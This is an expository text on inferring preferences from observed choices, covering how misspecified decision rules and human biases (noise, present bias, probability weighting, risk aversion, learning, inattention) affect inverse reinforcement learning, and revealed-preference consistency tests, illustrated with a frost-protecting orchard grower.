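### How people interpret each other's choices

Jern and colleagues tested whether people infer preferences by reversing a decision rule in this way. They showed 85 students 47 choices between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy or could tolerate a particular shock. A model that combined softmax with Bayes' rule produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

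With probit instead of softmax, the correlations were 0.97 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. A rule that made the chance of a choice proportional to its utility did almost as well for candy (0.96) but worse for shocks (0.71). The results are therefore stronger evidence for the idea that people reason backward from choices than for softmax in particular.

In another experiment, participants compared two people's choices and judged who liked a certain candy more. Some of the choices included duplicate options, which matter only if people choose noisily. Suppose someone chooses candy X over candy A. If that person is an exact maximiser, adding a second bag of A makes the choice no more informative. But someone who likes both candies equally and picks a bag at random takes X half the time from two bags and a third of the time from three, so choosing X from three is stronger evidence of a preference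 for it. Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect others to be perfect maximisers. This is evidence about how people interpret choices, which may not match how people make them.

### When a slightly wrong rule is good enough

A good fit does not show that the softmax rule is correct. If the reward for each action in each state can be any number, softmax can reproduce any choice frequencies that give every action a nonzero probability. With λ set to 1, setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's probability is enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore distinguishes the reward that a softmax model implies from the agent's own reward, which may differ. The observer also can't learn both the decision rule and the rewards from the same choices without further assumptions, so it is important to know how much harm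 a slightly wrong rule does.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an observer with unlimited data can make and still infer an adequate reward function, using two standards of adequacy. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

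An observer who assumes exact maximisation cannot meet either standard if the assumption is wrong in any way. The observer treats everything the agent does as optimal, so when the agent makes a mistake, the observer draws the wrong conclusion about what the agent wants.

Softmax is a less restrictive assumption. An observer who makes it will meet the weaker standard as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. The grower who errs on 27 percent of evenings regardless of the stakes meets this condition. Suppose this grower's c is 0.29 and the observer estimates 0.25. The observer still knows that heating is best at 0.3 and not at 0.2. But suppose the two kinds of evening are equally common and the grower must choose between heating every night and never heating. The observer will think the options are equally good, although never heating is better by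 0.04. To meet the stronger standard, the observer can be wrong only about λ.

Skalse and Abate's softmax agent plans as if its future choices will be perfect. They also studied an agent that values being unpredictable, and so may favour an action because it keeps options open. An observer who assumes this second agent can tolerate fewer errors than one who assumes the softmax agent, but more than one who assumes an exact maximiser.

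### How small errors can become large ones

None of these rules meets either standard if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even small errors in these can make the inferred ranking of policies differ greatly from the true one, though in 2023 they had expected the two to stay close. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

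Reward shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose that heating empties the tank for the next evening, and that the observer uses a discount factor of 0.95 when the grower's is 0.94. Suppose also that we add 95 to the grower's reward for heating and subtract 100 from the reward on an evening with an empty tank. At 0.95, the two changes cancel, so the observer cannot tell the altered rewards from the original ones. At 0.94, they add 95 − 94 = 1 to the value of heating, which is as much as the whole crop is worth. A smaller error in the discount factor would require larger numbers to have the same effect, but the theorem puts no limit on their size.

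In one of Skalse and Abate's examples about transition probabilities, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one above that square or the one below it. The average reward is 1 if all three landings have a reward of 1, and also if landing directly to the right has a reward of −1 and the other two landings have a reward of 2 each. The agent behaves the same way in both cases. But on a dry grid, where it always lands directly to the right, stepping right has a reward of 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

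Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage. A softmax agent with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, and so does one with exactly the opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the choice frequencies is enough to mistake one for the other. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a large one can consist almost entirely of shaping that has no effect on the agent's choices.

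### When errors stay bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they can construct an agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but causes a very large error in the inferred reward. They do this by changing the agent's action probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. They consider this unlikely in practice, because an agent that often turned the wheel by 10 degrees but almost never by 10.1 would be very strange.

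They then proved that under certain assumptions the error stays in proportion to how wrong the decision rule is:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/κ) × average divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the agent's choice probabilities differ from those the observer assumes. The average covers only the situations the agent encounters. The number κ measures how strongly the reward parameters affect the choice probabilities, and the proof requires it to be above zero everywhere.

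The frost example shows why κ matters. Suppose c is 0.25, the observer knows that λ is 0.05, and a faulty switch sometimes turns the heaters on by mistake. If the fault adds two percentage points to the share of heated evenings when the frost probability is 0.2, the observer's estimate of c falls only to 0.245. If it adds two points when the probability is 0.05, where the grower hardly ever heats, the estimate falls to 0.212. Choice frequencies at 0.05 respond so weakly to c that a small error in them causes a large error in the estimated cost.

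Hong and colleagues argue that their condition on κ is often natural. For instance, it implies that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. But they give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. They tested the theory on grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and data from human players. Small errors in the assumed decision rule did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

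### Why the verdicts differ

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the agent's behaviour best. This rules out the example with the 95 and the 100, where the observer could not tell the altered rewards from the original ones. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and consider the worst case, so one extreme pair is enough for a negative result. They acknowledge that an observer with good reason to exclude such pairs might avoid some of the problems. They also object that Hong and colleagues' assumption rarely holds in practice.

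The two groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate point out that this distance can be large after every reward is doubled, even though no decision changes, and very small between two reward functions that have tiny values but lead to opposite decisions.

Despite these differences, both results depend on whether different preferences lead to noticeably different choices. Skalse and Abate proved that a small error in the observed policy is harmless only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Hong and colleagues' condition on κ guarantees this for their measure of distance. The condition holds in the one-night frost problem if the observer knows λ and the only unknown is c, which must have a limited range. It can't hold in a Markov decision process if the rewards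 can include shaping.

Villin and colleagues get a positive result for many environments by restricting how the agent can depart from the assumed rule. They suppose that in every environment the agent behaves like a softmax agent with a reward function close to its true one. The loss from using the learned reward is then at most proportional to the sum of the estimation error, which shrinks with more demonstrations, and the agent's own shortfall from the best it could do, which remains however much data there is. If the grower's true c is 0.25 but the grower consistently acts as if it were 0.27, the observer will learn 0.27 and give advice only as good as the grower's own judgement.

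The theory does not cover exact maximisers, but the result also applies to an observer who assumes the wrong λ (the precision of the agent's choices), because this error is equivalent to rescaling the rewards. The bound on the resulting shortfall grows with the square of the relative error, so doubling the error from 10 to 20 percent quadruples the bound.

Some departures don't fit this restriction. The grower who doubles every forecast chance of frost acts as if c, the cost before any subsidy is deducted, were 0.25 before the heating subsidy and 0.3 afterwards. No single value of c explains both periods, and increasing λ doesn't help, because the grower always errs in the same direction.

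## Allowing for systematic errors in the agent's choices

Random errors average out over enough evenings, but a systematic error pushes every choice the same way. If the grower halves every forecast, the observer's estimate of c settles at twice the true value.

A noisy decision rule does not solve this. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats smoking as the best choice plus some noise will predict tomorrow's cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what the person values. To correct for an error like this, the observer has to write it into the decision rule, which requires knowing its form. (Learning a bias of unknown form is a harder problem.)

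### Where an error can enter

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) sort biases by the part of the planning equation they change. An unbiased agent picks the action a that maximises r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Replacing the maximum with a softmax gives a noisy agent. People who overestimate their control over chance events have the wrong transition probabilities P, and people who mind losses more than they enjoy gains have a distorted reward r. Someone who remembers only the best moment of a holiday replaces the sum of rewards over time with their maximum, and a short-sighted planner uses a discount factor β that is too low.

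Optimism also changes P. In Chan and colleagues' model, an optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose ω is 1 and the true chance of frost is 0.3. An unprotected crop is worth 1 without frost and 0 with it, so the optimist acts as if the chance of frost were 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7e), or about 0.14. An optimistic grower whose c is 0.2 therefore leaves the heaters off, and an observer who overlooks the optimism wrongly concludes that c is above 0.3.

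If the crop and the heating were both worth twice as much to this grower, the perceived chance would fall to 0.05. An optimist's probabilities depend on the utilities, so the observer can't work out the probabilities first and the utilities afterwards.

### Time inconsistency

In a standard Markov decision process, a reward t steps away has a weight of β^t, so each step of delay shrinks it by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. If k is 1 and t is in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because a day's wait halves the value of the larger sum. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because the weights 1/32 and 1/31 are almost equal, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100.

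*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are consecutive steps, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is more than the 0 for going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

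A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent expects to stick to it and buys the gym membership, but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will change its mind, so it doesn't buy the membership. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting can explain the naive agent's unused membership only as a mistake or as a preference for having a membership.

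Economists often replace the hyperbola with two numbers, the usual discount factor β and a present-bias factor b between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of everything after the present. The weights are then 1, bβ, bβ², bβ³ and so on. Suppose the grower bears the cost of heating tonight but gets the value of the crop at harvest, which is soon enough that we can ignore β. The grower heats when bp is at least c. If c is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the grower heats only when the chance of frost is at least 0.4, and an observer who overlooks the present bias estimates c at 0.4. In general, present bias makes immediate costs look larger, and delayed benefits smaller, than the agent would judge them in advance.

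A grower who halves every forecast would make the same choices on the night as the present-biased grower. To tell them apart, the observer could ask each grower a week ahead whether a contractor should run the heaters if the forecast is 0.3. The present-biased grower would say yes, because the cost and the benefit are both in the future and b cancels, while the grower who halves forecasts would still say no.

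### Inferring temptation and false beliefs together

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and discounting at the same time. Its agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They can choose between two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now but less good afterwards.

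Alice takes the shortest path to the café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Stable preferences don't explain this route, because she doesn't continue to the café and another donut store was closer to her starting point. A naive hyperbolic discounter would behave this way. From a distance Alice prefers the café, and she doesn't foresee that she will prefer donuts once she is close to them. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees this change, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store.

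The agents choose by softmax, using the expected utility

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where d is the delay from the present, and is 0 for the choice the agent is making now. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. A naive agent works it out with a delay of d + 1, as if its later self would still see things from today's distance. A sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, as its later self really will. Agents can also be wrong about which places are open, and they update these beliefs by Bayes' rule as they walk.

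The observer begins with uniform priors over the utilities, the beliefs, k, the amount of noise and the type of agent, and computes how probable each combination is given the walk. From Alice's walk it concludes that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, there is another explanation for her walk, which is that she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed and settled for the café.

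In another example, the agent ate donuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences against human judgement. In one experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. In another experiment, 71 people saw a single walk with no background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the three most common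 kinds of explanation also scored highest in the model. Temptation scored lower because it explains the walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

Finally, 50 people saw the three trips with two visits to the donut store, and 54 percent judged that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split, though people clearly did more than count visits. Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the inferences are right, since people and the model may be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find another standard.

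### Identifying discounting from choices

Without priors like these, we can learn nothing about discounting from choices alone. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studied softmax agents with accurate beliefs and a reference action of known utility. It proved that for any b and β, exactly one utility function reproduces the observed choices. For example, a grower who never prunes the trees may care little about next year's crop, or may care about it but hate pruning.

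The observer can learn how much later consequences matter to the agent by comparing two situations in which an action feels the same now but has different consequences later. Suppose pruning takes equal effort in two orchards but does more for next year's crop in one of them. If the grower prunes that orchard more often, the size of the difference in pruning shows how much next year matters to the grower.

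When next year is the last, this comparison reveals only the weight the grower gives to next year, which is the product bβ. To separate b from β, the observer needs a second comparison and at least three years of choices. Seen from the first year, the weight is multiplied by bβ between the first year and the second, but only by β between the second and the third. Over longer periods, several pairs of b and β may fit the choices, each with its own utility function, though the number of pairs is usually finite.

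Separating b from β is still hard in practice. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product of the two precisely, but not each one separately. A product of 0.63 might mean that b is 0.7 and β is 0.9, as for someone impulsive but fairly patient about the long run. It might also mean that b is 0.9 and β is 0.7, as for someone steadily impatient. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking instead for reversals of preference, or for people who pay to limit their own future options. A sophisticated grower might pay the contractor to take control of the heaters, while a naive one would see no need.

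Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, finds unique values for b, β and the utilities when the problem has a known last period and the utilities stay constant. For example, if a grower prunes less as retirement approaches, the change must come from having fewer periods left, because the work is no more unpleasant than before. The method also assumes rational expectations and some pairs of actions with equal immediate utility. Like Abbring and colleagues' method, it requires a sophisticated agent. According to Tsubota, an agent's degree of naivety can't be inferred from its choices, because naivety concerns what the agent expects to do later, and the data don't include those expectations.

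Because of reward shaping, even an observer who knows the discount function may be unable to advise the agent. In the gym example, suppose the reward for buying a membership rises by 20 and the rewards for then exercising or going home both fall by 40. These changes cancel at the hyperbolic weight of 1/2, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all behave as before. But an adviser who discounts by 0.95 a step would value the gym plan at 10.9 under the original rewards and −7.1 under the new ones, and so would recommend it only in the first case.

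Skalse and Abate proved that such pairs of reward functions exist in nearly every environment that is certain to end, if the agent and the adviser weight the next step differently. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a person's preferences from impatient behaviour and then help them act more patiently.

### Probability weighting

A grower may also know the chance of frost exactly and still give it too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replace probabilities with decision weights, which are usually too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. Their weighting function is

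w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With an exponent γ of 0.61, a 5 percent risk has a weight of about 0.13. If the grower weights the risk of losing the crop this way, they turn on the heaters when w(p) is at least c. A grower who starts protecting at a forecast of 0.05 therefore has a c of about 0.13, but an observer who assumes expected utility will put it at 0.05. The observer will conclude that the grower considers losing the crop as bad as 20 nights of heating, when the grower would accept only about 8 nights to prevent it. The error reverses for forecasts above about a third. A grower who waits until the forecast is 0.5 has a c of 0.42, but the observer will put it at 0.5.

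The choices look the same as those of a grower who mistakes a 5 percent chance for a 13 percent one. Asking each grower for the chance of frost can tell them apart, because the one who overweights it will say 5 percent. An observer who overlooks either error will wrongly predict how the grower responds to a heating subsidy.

The observer also has to know what the grower counts as a gain or a loss, because prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point and allows a different weighting function on each side. Tversky and Kahneman's exponent is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and using the exponent for losses lowers the weight of a 5 percent risk to 0.11. If the grower instead sees the harvest as a gain with a 95 percent chance, w(0.95) is 0.79 and c is about 0.21. The same decision to start heating at a 5 percent risk could therefore imply a c of 0.11 or 0.21. In the full theory,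 the observer must also allow for losses mattering more to the grower than equal gains.

Tversky and Kahneman showed the effect in 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, they could have $25,000 for certain or a bet that paid $75,000 for a large rise, nothing for a rise in a narrow middle range, and $25,000 otherwise. The second problem was the same, except that neither option paid anything if the index failed to reach the middle range. Removing the same $25,000 payment from both options should not change the choice of someone who maximises expected utility. Yet 68 percent chose the safer option in the first problem and 77 percent chose the riskier one in the second. No utility function fits the 53 percent who made both of these choices, whatever probabilities they had in mind.

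The formula is least reliable for rare events, where it would matter most to a grower. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. Researchers have nevertheless built the theory into reward learning. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) combines it with a model of how people reason about each other. Its example is two people leaving a room by different doors without colliding.

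### Attitude to risk

An agent that dislikes risk is not making an error by the standards of expected utility theory, but an observer is mistaken to assume that such an agent in a Markov decision process cares only about the average total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, suppose that the agent maximises the expected value of U(total reward). If U curves downwards, the agent avoids risk, and if it curves upwards, the agent seeks it.

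Suppose the grower's U is the square root of total income, a full crop is worth 1, and heating costs 0.36 in money. With no other income, heating gives √0.64 = 0.8 and leaving the heaters off gives 1 − p, so the grower heats when the chance of frost, p, is at least 0.2. An observer who assumes the grower is risk-neutral will conclude that heating costs 0.2. If the grower has savings worth ten crops, a single loss matters less, and the heaters stay off until p reaches about 0.35. Risk aversion therefore makes protection look cheaper than it is, and the size of the error depends on how much the agent already has.

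The agent's best choice now depends on both its current state and the reward it has collected so far. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take a safe €50 over a gamble between €150 and nothing if they have earned nothing yet, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods can't represent this because they make the policy depend on the state alone, so the observer has to add the reward collected so far to the state.

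Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a small five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on the money they had collected, so standard models would misdescribe most of the group. The group was small and unusual, though, and its members described their choices instead of playing for the money.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the rewards and has to learn only U. Even then, choices in one environment may not be enough to identify U. They construct cases in which two versions of U explain the same behaviour but have no optimal policy in common after the rewards or transition probabilities change. If the observer could see every optimal policy under all possible rewards and transition probabilities, only one U would fit them. For a limited number of environments, one of their algorithms checks whether a proposed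 U fits the choices to within a set tolerance, and another searches for a U that does. They leave the harder problem of learning the rewards and U together for later work.

### Agents that are still learning

A grower who is new to the valley may not yet know how unpleasant it is to light heaters at three in the morning. Suppose the grower first guesses that c is 0.4 and discovers over a season that it is 0.2. An observer who pools the choices from all the evenings will get an estimate between the two. To do better, the observer needs a model of how the grower learns.

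In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. They prove that such an agent need not reveal anything beyond its best action. For example, someone who orders the same dish every night is a no-regret learner whether it is the only good dish on the menu or all the dishes are equally good. The observer can still give useful advice by recommending whatever the agent did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following this advice in a one-state problem exceeds the bound on the agent's own loss by at most 1.

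The observer can learn more from a softmax agent whose reward estimates approach the true rewards, by inferring the rewards from how often the agent has taken each action. The agent's early mistakes stay in the count but make up a shrinking share of it. If the agent's total estimation error grows in proportion to √T over T rounds, so does the observer's, and the average error per round shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the model doesn't capture human limitations, since a perfect softmax agent would have to estimate every value perfectly.

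Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the agent currently believes about the rewards instead of the true rewards. They imagine watching a friend play slot machines without seeing the payouts. The friend plays each machine with roughly the probability that it is the best one, given what they have seen. In the simplest version of their model, this probability is

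q = v((μ − κ)/σ),

where μ is the friend's estimate of the machine's average payout, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, v is a known function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows the friend's initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary, σ depends only on how often the friend has played each machine. The observer can therefore reverse v to find how far apart the friend thinks the machines are.

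Suppose v is the normal distribution function, σ is 0.1 for each of two machines, and the friend plays the better-looking one 84 percent of the time. The estimates are then one σ above and one σ below κ, so the friend thinks the machines differ by 0.2. The calculation becomes unstable when the friend almost always plays the same machine. A probability of 0.999 implies a difference of 0.62 and a probability of 0.9999 implies 0.74, but it would take thousands of plays to tell those probabilities apart.

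The true payouts are harder still to recover, because an efficient learner soon stops playing bad machines. Petriconi and colleagues cite a proof by Guo and co-authors that, for such a learner, the observer's error can shrink no faster than about 1/√(log T), where T is the number of plays. Increasing the number of plays from a thousand to a million lowers this limit by only about 30 percent.

### When a known error helps

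Systematic errors can make an agent's utilities easier to infer if the observer knows about them. Suppose c is either 0.2 or 0.3 and the forecast is 0.5. A grower who believes the forecast will light the heaters in both cases, so the observer learns nothing about c. A grower who halves it will act on 0.25 and light them only if c is 0.2, so the observer can tell which value is correct. The bias doesn't always help. If the forecast is 0.25, a grower who believes it will light the heaters only if c is 0.2, while one who halves it will leave them off in both cases.

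Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. They created 20 small random Markov decision processes, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer the correct model of the agent's bias. For every kind of bias they tried, except one modelled on prospect theory, at least one strength of bias led to better inferences than perfect rationality. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

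In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever reward function they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. Watching these short-sighted drivers removed half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward, compared with less than 1 percent for the drivers who planned further ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

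If the observer models the bias wrongly, the result can be worse than making no inference. Suppose the grower with a c of 0.2 halves a forecast of 0.3 and leaves the heaters off. An observer who thinks the grower believed the forecast will rule out 0.2 and settle on 0.3, when even odds between the two values would have been closer to the truth. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed softmax choices often did worse with a biased agent than one who kept the prior.

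The observer doesn't need to model the bias exactly. An observer who thinks the grower multiplies forecasts by 0.6, when the true figure is 0.5, will assume the grower acted on 0.18 and so will not rule out c = 0.2. In the simulations, getting the kind of bias right but its strength wrong was often much better than assuming softmax. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. The agents were simulated because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and most people have several biases at once.

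### Sensible uses of limited attention

Some apparent errors may be sensible ways to save time or attention. Suppose c is 0.2 and the effort of checking the detailed forecast lowers the grower's utility by 0.02. In April, the forecast chance of frost is 0.6 on one evening in four and zero on the rest. Checking lets the grower protect the crop on the risky evenings, which is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 each time, or 0.1 per evening on average, so it is worth the effort. In May, only one evening in 40 is risky. Checking is then worth 0.01 per evening, which is less than 0.02, so the grower does better to leave the heaters off without looking.

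An observer who sees the heaters off on a bad evening in May and assumes the grower read the forecast will conclude that c is above 0.6. Leaving the heaters off was a mistake given the forecast, but the grower hadn't read it, and not reading it was part of a good policy given the cost of checking. To infer c correctly, the observer has to treat checking as a separate decision with its own cost. Rawat and Rust cite work by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak that uses this idea, known as rational inattention, to explain how people comment on YouTube videos.

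This explanation makes different predictions from a fixed bias. If the crop became three times as valuable while heating and checking cost the same, a bad evening's protection would be worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and the grower would start checking in May, whereas a grower who neglects May forecasts out of habit would not. Without such evidence, an observer who can choose any cost of attention can make almost any neglect look sensible. Records of when the grower opened the forecast, or how long they spent reading it, would put some limits on that cost.

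## Checking the assumptions against the data

An observer who has estimated a grower's utilities can check whether those utilities reproduce the grower's choices. A softmax model with unrestricted rewards can always pass this check.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose a softmax agent with a noise scale λ of 1 takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The reward log π(a | s) reproduces these choices, and as Rawat and Rust point out, it does so even when the agent plans ahead. To see why, suppose that every state has a value of zero. The future then adds nothing to the value of an action, so

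Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + β × 0 = log π(a | s).

If the noise stands for hidden reasons, the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions. This agrees with the starting assumption. The softmax rule then gives action a a probability of exp(log π(a | s))/1 = π(a | s), exactly as observed.

The derivation works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, so the observer would get the same perfect fit whatever beliefs they assumed. The log-probability reward is the true reward plus shaping, with the agent's true value function as Φ. Today's reward therefore includes everything the agent expects from the future, which implies that the agent would never respond to new transition probabilities. A grower with this reward would light the heaters just as often if the supplier started refilling the tank sooner.

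Data can contradict a model with fewer free numbers. Suppose the observer assumes a single c and a single λ for all evenings, and the grower protects the crop on 27 percent of evenings when the chance of frost is 0.2 and on 73 percent when it is 0.3. These two frequencies give c = 0.25 and λ = 0.05 but can't test the model, because any two such frequencies could be fitted this way. Evenings with a 0.4 chance of frost provide a test. The model predicts that the grower will protect the crop on 95 percent of them, so a figure of 80 percent would count against it. But this test would miss a grower who doubles every forecast q, because (2q − c)/λ equals (q − c/2)/(λ/2). The observer would fit every evening perfectly with half the true c and half the true λ.

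### Testing for consistency

Exact maximisation is easier to test, because contradictory choices leave the feasible set empty. The observer can then work out how far the choices are from being consistent. Suppose the grower's record covers 100 evenings at 0.2 and 100 at 0.3. Any c between 0.2 and 0.3 makes 27 choices at each probability mistakes, so the observer would have to change 54 of the 200 choices. The mistakes look less serious if the observer measures how much expected utility each one lost, which is at most 0.05 with c = 0.25.

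Economists use a similar measure for people who spend a budget. Suppose someone divides 12 tokens between accounts A and B, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. In round one, a point in A costs 1 token and a point in B costs 2, and the person buys 2 points in A and 5 in B. In round two the prices are swapped, and the person buys 5 points in A and 2 in B. In each round, the person could have bought the other round's combination for 9 tokens and had 3 left over, but didn't, so no utility function that increases with the points in each account can explain both choices.

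The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. A person reveals a preference for one purchase over another by choosing it when the other was affordable. The preference is strict if the other would have left money over. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out any chain of these preferences that returns to its starting point and includes a strict one. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, gives the full theorem. A set of purchases x₁, x₂ and so on, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, satisfies the axiom if and only if there are numbers V and positive numbers m such that

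V_k ≤ V_j + m_j p_j · (x_k − x_j) for every pair of purchases k and j.

V_k is the utility of purchase k, m_j is the utility of an extra token in round j, and p_j · x_k is what purchase k would have cost in that round. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, like those that define the grower's feasible set. One half of the proof, which also appears in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), is short. If each purchase in a chain is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as the first, then all are equally good, so no preference among them can be strict.

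To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, the observer shrinks every budget to a fraction e of its size and ignores any purchase the smaller budget would not have covered. The index is the largest e that removes the contradictions. In the example it is 9/12 = 0.75, so the person may have wasted up to a quarter of the budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can miss a violation. If one purchase would have cost exactly the whole budget in another round, even the smallest cut removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

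Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a task of this kind to 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch panel, each with 25 different budgets. The mean index was 0.881, so removing the contradictions required cutting budgets by about 12 percent on average. Younger people and those with more income or education scored higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. People may score low because they click in the wrong place, follow a rule of thumb or have preferences that shift between rounds.

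A high score can be misleading too. Someone who puts everything in account A every time has an index of 1, even though A is no more likely to pay out and is often more expensive. Someone who cares only about the chances should treat the two accounts alike, so Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, to detect this. In the example above, round two is the mirror image of round one. Someone who made only the first choice would have an index of 1 without the mirror image and 0.75 with it. In the Dutch panel, adding the mirror images lowered the mean index from 0.881 to 0.733.

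People who are consistent in one setting may not be in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the consistency of people's supermarket purchases with that of their risky choices in an experiment and found no correlation between the two.

### Testing for expected utility

Afriat's test allows any increasing utility function, but most methods for learning utilities assume expected utility. Let μ_A and μ_B be the chances that each account pays out, p_A and p_B the prices, and u(x) the utility of x points. If an expected-utility maximiser dislikes risk and buys points in both accounts, then

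u′(x_A)/u′(x_B) = (p_A/μ_A)/(p_B/μ_B).

The utility of one more point, u′, falls as points accumulate, so the person should buy fewer points in the account whose price is higher relative to its probability. Round one violates this if the person knows that the accounts are equally likely to pay out. An observer who doesn't know the person's probabilities can't detect a violation from round one alone, because the person may think B is much more likely to pay out. But no fixed probabilities can explain both rounds, because B would have to be more likely than A in round one and less likely in round two.

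Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far the person's odds would have to be from the true odds to explain the choices. In the example, B must be twice as likely as A in round one and half as likely in round two, so the odds are off by a factor of 2. They prove that if an error of a given size in beliefs can reconcile the choices with expected utility, so can an error of the same size in prices or in utilities, and vice versa. Some assumption is therefore wrong, but we can't tell which one from the choices, because in round one the person may have thought that B was twice as likely as A, misread B's price as 1, or briefly cared twice as much about points in B.

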